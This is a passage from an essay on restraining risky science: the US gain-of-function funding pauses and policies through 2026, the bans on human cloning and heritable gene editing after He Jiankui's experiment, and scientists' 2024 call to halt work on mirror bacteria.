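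The government took more than three years to meet its own condition for ending the pause. The NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing projects one at a time, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Officials had still not decided what to do with a few of the halted studies, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies*. Kawaoka said his team would now propose experiments it had been unable to do, CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported.

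### Two estimates of the risk

During the pause, researchers tried to calculate how dangerous the work was. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had already argued for safer methods in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014). In December 2014, he and Thomas Inglesby, who directed the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore, published an estimate of the risk in the journal *mBio*.

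Lipsitch and Inglesby started with American laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens at biosafety level 3, roughly the old P3. Four staff infections had been recorded there in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby then used simulations of how often a single infection with an easily transmissible flu virus would spread widely.

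| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year** | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **Chance that an infection starts a pandemic** | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic, per laboratory-year** | 0.01% | about 0.1% |
| **Expected deaths, per laboratory-year** | 2,000 | 1.4 million |

The expected deaths are the chance of a pandemic multiplied by the number of people it would kill, so the ends of the range imply pandemics that kill about 20 million and 1.4 billion people. Most of the spread in the last row comes from uncertainty about how lethal the virus would be. Most people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but nobody knew whether a version that spread easily would be nearly as deadly, or how many mild cases doctors had missed.

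Fouchier replied in the same journal a few weeks later. He estimated that his laboratory's work would set off an outbreak less than once in about 33 billion years. That is a yearly chance of about 3 in 100 billion, between 3 million and 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

The estimates differed partly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average for many laboratories, whereas Fouchier considered one purpose-built facility with a small staff. He pointed out that none of the recorded American infections had involved a virus. He lowered his estimate of the chance of infection further to account for the extra containment and staff vaccination, and lowered that of onward spread to account for antiviral drugs and quarantine. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread well among people.

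It is reasonable to credit a careful laboratory for its precautions, but multiplying their risk reductions together assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory starts with a yearly pandemic risk of 0.01% and adds seven precautions, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the risk falls to one in 100 billion. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a single mistake defeats all seven, the risk is about one in 10 million, which is still small but 10,000 times higher. The contamination of the flu culture in 2014 was that kind of mistake, because people who think they are handling a mild virus don't take the precautions meant for a deadly one.

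Lipsitch and Inglesby similarly objected in their reply that Fouchier had little data to support the size of his reductions. The absence of viral infections from the American figures was also weak reassurance, because laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them. Fouchier's figure is therefore not a credible estimate of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has a sounder basis, although an average that includes less well-equipped laboratories may overstate the danger of the best ones.

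A decade without a pandemic caused by this research could not settle the dispute, because even by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, 100 laboratory-years of work had only a 1% to 10% chance of causing one. More data on ordinary laboratory accidents would have helped, but laboratories were not generally required to publish it. The government paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a risk-benefit analysis, which was delivered in April 2016. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so it mostly compared the risks of enhanced viruses with those of natural ones. This comparison could identify the riskier experiments but could not establish whether any experiment was safe enough.

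The benefits were just as hard to measure. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis by Michael Selgelid, describes the argument by Lipsitch and his colleagues that risky experiments should be compared with safer ways of getting similar knowledge. On that view, an experiment that helps prepare for a pandemic may still be unjustified if a less dangerous one would help nearly as much. Supporters of the riskier experiments answered that only a test in a living mammal could show which mutations matter. This is plausible for some questions, but it does not show that health officials would act differently once they had the answers.

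### Case-by-case review and COVID-19

The 2017 framework let funding agencies decide on most projects themselves, but they had to refer a proposal to a health department committee if they expected the work to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Scientists may have proposed little dangerous work, or the NIH may have referred too little of it. Outsiders could not tell which, because the department did not routinely publish the reviews. In January 2020, *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) called for the government to publish the reviews before the work began and to seek a common international approach.

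COVID-19 then made the dispute among specialists a partisan one. The pandemic began in Wuhan, where the Institute of Virology had received NIH money for research on bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. The NIH had decided that this research did not need the committee's review. In October 2021 it told Congress that a modified virus had unexpectedly made mice sicker than the original did, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. The episode showed that a review based on the results a funder expects can miss what an experiment actually produces. It is not evidence that American money caused the pandemic, because the viruses in these experiments were only distant relatives of the one that causes COVID-19.

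American intelligence agencies have disagreed, mostly with low confidence, about whether the pandemic came from an infected animal or a laboratory. The case for tighter rules does not depend on the answer, because laboratory infections happen regardless of how the pandemic began. But the possibility of a leak changed who was paying attention to the research. The main public fear shifted from terrorists copying a published method, in 2012, to an accident in American-funded research in China, after 2020. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency that would review risky projects before any department could fund them.

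The Biden administration issued a broader review policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the policy to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan research, and noted that it was narrower than a version proposed the year before. Epstein criticises the policy for dropping the No Blue Sky principle. A funder could now weigh the benefits of studying a pathogen against its risks even if the pathogen was unlikely to arise outside a laboratory.

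### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In an executive order signed the day before, President Trump told officials to replace it within 120 days and to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June the NIH said it would terminate such projects in "countries of concern" and in other countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

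It suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu (2026), which carried a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually regard it as a likely source of a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves.

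The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July and arrived more than ten months late. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere. It also creates a class of "potential" cases, which agencies may fund only after a new review body has recommended them and confirmed that they fall outside the ban. Universities must check all their life-science research against the definitions, and the lead scientist on each proposal must attest to the result in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists report nothing to review.

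The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that funders would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. This is an improvement on the 2017 framework, although the funding agencies set up the new body and it only makes recommendations. Reason (2025) noted that oversight fully independent of the department that pays for the research would need an act of Congress.

In late 2026 the suspensions of 2025 still applied to projects already flagged. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspensions will end only when agencies have published guidance and the review body exists. The body was due within 90 days of the policy. The guidance is due within 120 days according to one passage of the policy and 180 according to another, which means mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency also proposed in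 August to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with rules for all biological hazards, and took comments until 19 October.

### Where to draw the line

Over 14 years the class of restricted experiments has grown from one virus to every pathogen.

| | Work covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers' pause, 2012** | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Voluntary stop |
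| **Funding pause, 2014** | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | No new federal money, with exemptions |
| **Review framework, 2017** | Enhancing a pathogen so that it is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review by the health department |
| **Federal policy, 2026** | Seven kinds of change to any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal money |

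A list of named pathogens is easy to apply because a scientist knows whether a freezer contains H5N1. But a list omits anything its writers did not think to include, as happened with the Novichok agents in chemical weapons control, and it would not cover a newly discovered coronavirus. A definition based on outcomes covers new pathogens, but it requires a forecast of the experiment's result, and scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict what will happen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, made this objection to the 2026 policy.

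Defining dangerous research by its outcomes also fails to distinguish it from ordinary medicine. The seven outcomes on the 2026 list include making a pathogen resistant to treatment and changing which species it can infect. Drug developers routinely study how a virus becomes resistant to a new antiviral, and regulators expect to see the results. Vaccine makers adapt flu strains to grow well in eggs, and researchers adapt human viruses to mice to test treatments. The 2017 framework dealt with this by exempting surveillance and vaccine production. It also excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains.

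The 2026 policy relies instead on a second condition, that the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly. This condition should exclude most mouse and vaccine studies, and the policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. But "could" sets no minimum probability. Banned projects may also be hard to distinguish from reviewable ones, since a project is banned if it poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and reviewable if it has a mere potential for one. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

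The penalties encourage universities to read the definition broadly. If a project unexpectedly falls into the banned class, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Both the scientist and the university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years for failing to recognise such a project. Flagging a harmless project only delays it, by about 90 days if the federal review keeps to schedule, so a cautious university will flag too much or steer its staff towards other subjects. The American Society for Microbiology fears that result. Its strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

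Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, welcomes the policy's breadth. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he argues that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do, and that the policy rightly puts responsibility on the scientists who know the work best. He has a good case for reviewing doubtful projects individually. The suspensions of antibody studies that involve no pathogen are harder to defend, and they came from a definition much like the one now in force.

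The government could adopt a narrower ban by restoring the No Blue Sky principle and forbidding only pathogens that are likely to spread widely among people and unlikely to arise naturally. This would leave nearly all tuberculosis research unaffected, but it might not have stopped the two H5N1 studies, because Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that such a virus might arise naturally.

### Work that someone else pays for

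All these American rules depend on public money. In 2022 a team at Boston University tested a modified version of the COVID-19 virus without asking the NIH first. The university's safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiments, and the university said it had no duty to ask the NIH because it had paid for the work itself. The NIH looked into the matter but had little direct authority over work it had not funded.

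The 2024 policy said that institutions receiving any federal life-science money should apply similar oversight to research funded by others, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times. The 2026 policy goes further and requires these institutions to report privately funded gain-of-function research every year. This covers most academic laboratories, because nearly every major American university takes federal money. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) was still pointing out that gap in November.

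The American government also had influence abroad because it had funded the work in Rotterdam. When the NIH stops funding a foreign laboratory, the research may end, or it may continue with local money and without the American conditions on safety and reporting. The risk of a pandemic does not depend on who funds the research. The 2026 policy "encourages global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, but it does not offer other governments an agreement to join or a way to check one another's laboratories.

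## Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Cloning a person or editing an embryo's genes could cause miscarriages, sick children and harmful changes that pass to later generations. There is also an ethical worry that parents and companies will come to treat children as products. Neither practice can start a pandemic, but the case matters for Joy's proposal because one scientist made gene-edited babies in 2018 even though almost every scientific body and government that had considered the question opposed it.

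### The bans that followed Dolly

In February 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an udder cell of an adult ewe. They had removed the genetic material from an egg, fused the egg with the udder cell and placed the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

Within days President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private researchers to hold back voluntarily. That November the members of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, declared that countries should not permit reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a child). The Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against it for signature in January 1998. Many countries also passed their own laws. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*, quote cloning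 bans from countries including Burundi, Peru and Zambia, although Zambia's minister may grant exemptions. The United States never passed a general federal ban.

France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against human reproductive cloning in 2001. Nearly every government opposed such cloning, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for stem cell research, which Britain, China and several other countries wanted to allow. Because of this dispute, the negotiators gave up on a treaty, leaving even reproductive cloning without a binding worldwide ban. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

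### Why nobody is known to have cloned a person

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, claimed one in December 2002 but never allowed a genetic test.

Much of the explanation is that cloning primates is hard. In January 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned macaque monkeys. They had transferred 79 embryos made from a fetus's cells into 21 surrogates, which led to six pregnancies and two healthy babies. They also tried adult cells, which anyone hoping to copy a living person would have to use. Transferring 181 of those embryos into 42 surrogates led to 22 pregnancies and two live births, but both babies died soon afterwards. Even at the better rate, producing one healthy child would take about ten surrogate mothers.

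It is hard to tell whether restraint or technical difficulty has prevented human cloning, because the bans may have kept it difficult. Researchers could not openly practise on women as the Shanghai team did on monkeys. Difficulty alone probably explains the early years, since no one obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo until a team in Oregon did so in 2013.

Demand for human cloning has also been low. Infertile couples can use IVF (fertilisation in a laboratory) or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a genetic copy of someone. Some demand probably exists, since some owners pay tens of thousands of dollars for a clone of a dead pet. But because few people want human cloning and cloning usually fails, a ban on it is weak evidence that a ban on a useful technology would hold.

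### The conditions of 2015

Heritable editing became a practical possibility after 2012 with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. A change made in an early embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so it can pass to later generations.

Scientists held the first International Summit on Human Gene Editing in Washington in December 2015. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports that the organisers unanimously called making genetically modified children "irresponsible" unless scientists knew it was safe. They also wanted regulatory oversight and a broad social consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos.

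The norm was therefore provisional, like Asilomar's list of deferred experiments. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* surveyed the positions of professional and official bodies and found that most opposed heritable editing at the time. Some, however, favoured a moratorium, and a committee of the American academies tentatively supported heritable editing under strict conditions. None of these bodies could have stopped anyone from attempting it, and nobody had settled who would decide when the conditions were met.

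### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR-Cas9 on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

The medical case was very poor. Clinics can already prevent HIV infection from the father by washing the sperm before fertilisation, so the edit could at most protect the girls from catching the virus later in life. One twin still had a working copy of the gene, and the changes did not match the natural mutation that protects some people. CRISPR-Cas9 also cuts both strands of the DNA, and later embryo studies found that this could cause large unintended changes, possibly even the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited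 babies*).

An investigation by the provincial government found that He Jiankui had forged ethics approval. It also found that he had other people give blood in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules barred men with HIV from fertility treatment. Some of the doctors involved reportedly did not know that the embryos had been edited.

Several scientists abroad knew about He Jiankui's project, but none raised the alarm publicly. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral supervisor, was involved in it, though Deem's lawyers denied that he had done research on people. Stephen Quake of Stanford University advised He Jiankui to get ethical approval, and Matthew Porteus, also of Stanford, told him not to go ahead. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, objected, and asked not to hear more. Stanford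 later cleared its researchers of misconduct, finding that they had expressed serious concerns to He Jiankui.

Joy had hoped scientists would report violators even at serious personal risk. The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans risked much less, but they had no obvious authority to tell, and he had assured some of them that he had approval. Eminent colleagues privately told him they disapproved, but he went ahead. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe gene editing.

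The journalist Antonio Regalado exposed the experiment on 25 November 2018, after finding documents in a Chinese clinical trial register. He Jiankui had planned to announce it himself, and released videos within hours. He then defended the work at the second international summit in Hong Kong. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

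His wish for recognition made him easy to catch. If someone edited an embryo for a paying couple and told nobody, the child would look like any other, and investigators would find the edit only if they had a reason to test the family's DNA.

### Whether others followed

The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos, but the health ministry called this premature and he did not report a pregnancy. In July 2026, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) still described He Jiankui as the "first and only known" researcher to have engineered embryos for implantation.

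That is a better record than the defector formula might suggest, given that many fertility clinics could attempt the technique. The groups able to do it were evidently very reluctant. The prison sentence may have helped, and the method's poor safety also helped because it gave cautious doctors a strong reason to wait.

McCarthy's article also gives a reason not to infer too much from the absence of known cases. It describes the death of a girl in a gene-editing trial at a Shanghai hospital in 2025. Her parents said they had paid $860,000 towards developing the treatment. The hospital's ethics board found that the treatment had definitely contributed to her death, but the doctors and their institutions never disclosed the death, and it became public only when journalists reported it. The treatment's changes would not have been inherited, so it did not breach the norm on heritable editing.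 But a small clinic could probably keep the birth of a healthy child quiet, given that an established hospital was able to do so with a death.

### What national laws say

The most detailed survey of national rules, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), examined 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96 of them. The table combines its counts with the breakdown in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

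| | Editing embryos in the laboratory | Using edited embryos to start a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited outright** | 19 | 70 |
| **Prohibited with exceptions** | 4 | 5 |
| **Explicitly permitted** | 11 | 0 |
| **No policy or no clear position** | 62 | 21 |

Darnovsky, who then ran the Center for Genetics and Society, concluded that a global agreement could be within reach. The center campaigns against heritable editing, but it published its data, and the agreement among countries is impressive. The count is less reassuring about enforcement, because it includes guidelines and codes as well as statutes. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China and Japan among the countries that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. Colombia and Panama punish genetic manipulation but make a large exception for work aimed at treating disease, which is the purpose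 embryo-editing companies now give.

Many of the statutes were written before CRISPR, so lawyers have to interpret how they apply to it. South Africa's law, for example, defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being", which might also cover gene editing.

### The dispute over a moratorium

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned the experiment, but they also said in their closing statement that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records. Some scientists thought this was the wrong response to a breach. In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, and 14 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium.

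Under the proposal, countries would voluntarily promise to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, explain that the proposal covered implanting edited embryos and making children from edited eggs or sperm, but not laboratory research or the treatment of existing patients.

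Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR-Cas9 with Charpentier, did not sign the call for a moratorium. Stem Cell Network NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* (2019) reports that she preferred the science academies' effort to write international standards. David Baltimore, a signatory of the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA who had chaired both summits, disliked the word "moratorium" because it suggested firm rules that would be hard to change. The academies' position was less clear. Yeager, in *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*, counted them among the supporters, but their leaders were setting up a commission to define criteria for going ahead.

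Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* objected that a moratorium would not have deterred He Jiankui, who had acted secretly and against a clear consensus. They were probably right about him, but companies and fertility clinics need investors, licences and customers, and a government's official commitment to a moratorium would affect all three. Under a formal moratorium, a scientist in Quake's position would also have known that no ethics committee could approve the plan.

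No government adopted Lander's scheme, and the third summit in 2023 said only that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members edit patients' cells, and a scandal over gene-edited babies could damage that field too.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

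By then investors were interested. About 100 people met in Berkeley, California, in June 2025 to discuss new reproductive technology, including editing embryos to make people smarter and stronger as well as healthier. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York.

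The San Francisco company Preventive has raised $30 million, and its backers include OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company has no current plans to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

Origin is at an early stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the company takes stem cells from donated embryos that carry inherited diseases and tests which editing tools correct the mutations safely. Tie had a personal relationship with He Jiankui after his release, but says he has no part in the company. She hopes the company's data will persuade Congress to change the law.

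Gene-editing tools have improved, and base editing can now change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In a June 2026 preprint, a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported using it on early human embryos without detectable chromosome damage. Egli had led a 2020 study that found CRISPR could make embryos lose whole chromosomes. His team still called clinical use "premature" (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*).

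Most families at risk of an inherited disease can already have their embryos tested and choose one without the mutation. Nicole Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin with her husband, has a condition that causes growths in the bowel and often leads to cancer. Each of her embryos has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of five is unaffected. But an unaffected embryo may not become a baby. After several rounds of IVF, the couple had one unaffected embryo, and they lost the pregnancy. Editing would give them more embryos to try. Only a much smaller group, such as couples in which both partners have cystic fibrosis, would need editing to have an unaffected genetic child.

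Critics are suspicious because this medical market is so narrow. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement", which Tie denies. A company that expected to treat only rare cases would struggle to repay its investors, but that does not show what any particular founder intends.

### Law and practice in late 2026

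China made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Japan, whose earlier prohibition carried no penalties, passed a similar law on 17 July 2026. Anyone who implants an edited embryo will face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The ban also covers embryos from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Basic research remains legal, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting. The penalties apply from 24 July 2027, according to UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*.

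The American ban is odder because it works through the Food and Drug Administration's budget. Developers must apply to the agency before testing a new medical product on people. Since 2015 Congress has attached a paragraph to the agency's annual budget forbidding it to acknowledge any application that involves a heritably modified embryo. Such an application legally counts as never received, so no trial can legally begin. Congress has to renew the paragraph every year, and in 2019 a House subcommittee briefly dropped it. Another budget provision denies federal money to research that destroys embryos, but private laboratories may still do such research. The government therefore has no grants to withdraw from Origin or Preventive, whereas the threat of losing grants kept most university biologists within the recombinant DNA rules.

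Alta Charo, a bioethicist and lawyer, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics set up wherever the rules are loosest. Preventive has reportedly considered doing early research in the United Arab Emirates. The same American budget paragraph blocks "three-person IVF", which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria (small structures that power the cell) with a donor's. A few months before Congress first passed that paragraph, a New York doctor transferred such an embryo in Mexico, and the mother gave birth in April 2016. Ten years later, the health news site STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offered the procedure to foreign patients.

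## Mirror bacteria: giving up a technology before it exists

In December 2024, 38 scientists called on everyone to stop trying to create mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are all mirror images of the natural ones. Several of the scientists had previously wanted to make one.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts, but you can't turn one to fit exactly over the other. Many molecules also come in two such forms, a property chemists call chirality. Louis Pasteur first demonstrated it in 1848. Living things almost always use only one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Nobody knows why life uses these forms rather than their mirror images.

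Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell work by fitting together, as a glove fits a hand. People can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it. Enzymes that break down ordinary proteins have trouble with mirror-image ones, which therefore last longer in the body, and drug companies already use this property. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at the National University of Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid.

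Unlike such molecules, a mirror bacterium could copy itself. In theory, a cell with every molecule reversed would work just like an ordinary one, because its parts would still fit one another. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so mirror bacteria will not arise from existing life unless somebody makes them.

### Why mirror bacteria might spread

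*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 38 scientists in *Science*, sets out the danger. Bacteria regularly get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally lets the immune system display pieces of an invader, and they did not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked. They would not need adaptations to a particular host, so they might infect people, livestock and crops.

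Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and amoebae might be unable to digest them. The main disadvantage for mirror bacteria would be finding food, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the group judged that many environments contain enough of these for common bacteria to grow. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

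Most antibiotics are handed too, so few existing ones would be likely to work. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. The group also did not accept the solution from Asilomar in 1975, which was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Evolution or human error could undo that weakness, and other people could repeat the work without building it in.

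The argument relies on experiments with mirror molecules and on general biology. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 299-page technical report that accompanied the article. In *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the biosecurity specialist Paul-Enguerrand Fady says that scientists should next check whether immune systems really would miss mirror bacteria. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because the sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones vary in handedness between species. Fady's organisation, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has proposed experiments that could safely reduce some of the uncertainty without bringing anyone closer to making the bacteria.

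The best independent support comes from Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). The most alarming prediction, that mirror bacteria would spread through the world's ecosystems, is also the hardest to test, because nobody could confirm it without making the organism.

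### The researchers who changed their minds

Scientists had pointed out the danger long before 2024. In 1992 a group writing in *Science* warned that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", but nobody followed up with a thorough study. *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts that the geneticist George Church initially told *Wired* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people.

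Public funders treated mirror cells as an interesting challenge. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a team $4 million (according to Ireland) or $3 million (according to Asimov Press) to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Chinese and European public funders also supported related work.

The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay had hoped to help create mirror life, but by 2024 they opposed it and had signed the *Science* article, as had Church and the synthetic biologists John Glass and Craig Venter. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala said that she could list what would have to happen before anyone could build a mirror cell, and that it was "not science fiction anymore".

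The researchers gave up a goal that had attracted them for years. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former mirror-cell researcher remembered the work as "thrilling basic research" with possible uses in medicine. They gave up less than they might have, because the goal was still remote and their recommendations still allowed research on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells. But unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974, they did not expect to resume after a few months. Their change of mind makes the warning more credible, since specialists rarely exaggerate the case for stopping their own research.

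The group estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away. Two of its members, writing for Think Global Health, put it at 10 to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, possibly with help from AI, might shorten that time. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could grow and divide for a few generations. The Singapore scientists do not consider it alive, but it shows that synthetic-cell research is advancing. Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) reports a fear that mirror life could arrive sooner than scientists expected in 2024.

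### Promises since 2024

The 38 scientists wanted governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and funders to refuse to pay for it. Ireland reports that several American funders have since refused. Some also want the synthetic biology they fund to avoid making mirror life easier to create. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Cuéllar and colleagues point out that a researcher turned away by one funder can try another, so as many funders as possible, especially the largest, need to make these commitments.

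In February 2025, participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement asking that nobody create mirror life until strong evidence has ruled out severe dangers, Ireland reports. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, though it can only advise governments and cannot bind them.

Two United Nations bodies addressed mirror life in early 2026. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), published in February, found few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity and technical ambition. On 9 March, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the secretary-general, published a brief titled *Mirror Life*. The board considered the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", and proposed that a dedicated global forum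 define red lines before anyone could make such life.

In July 2026, the American government went beyond advice and classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, for which it prohibits federal funding, according to The Straits Times. This is the strongest measure any government is reported to have taken, though it works by withholding money.

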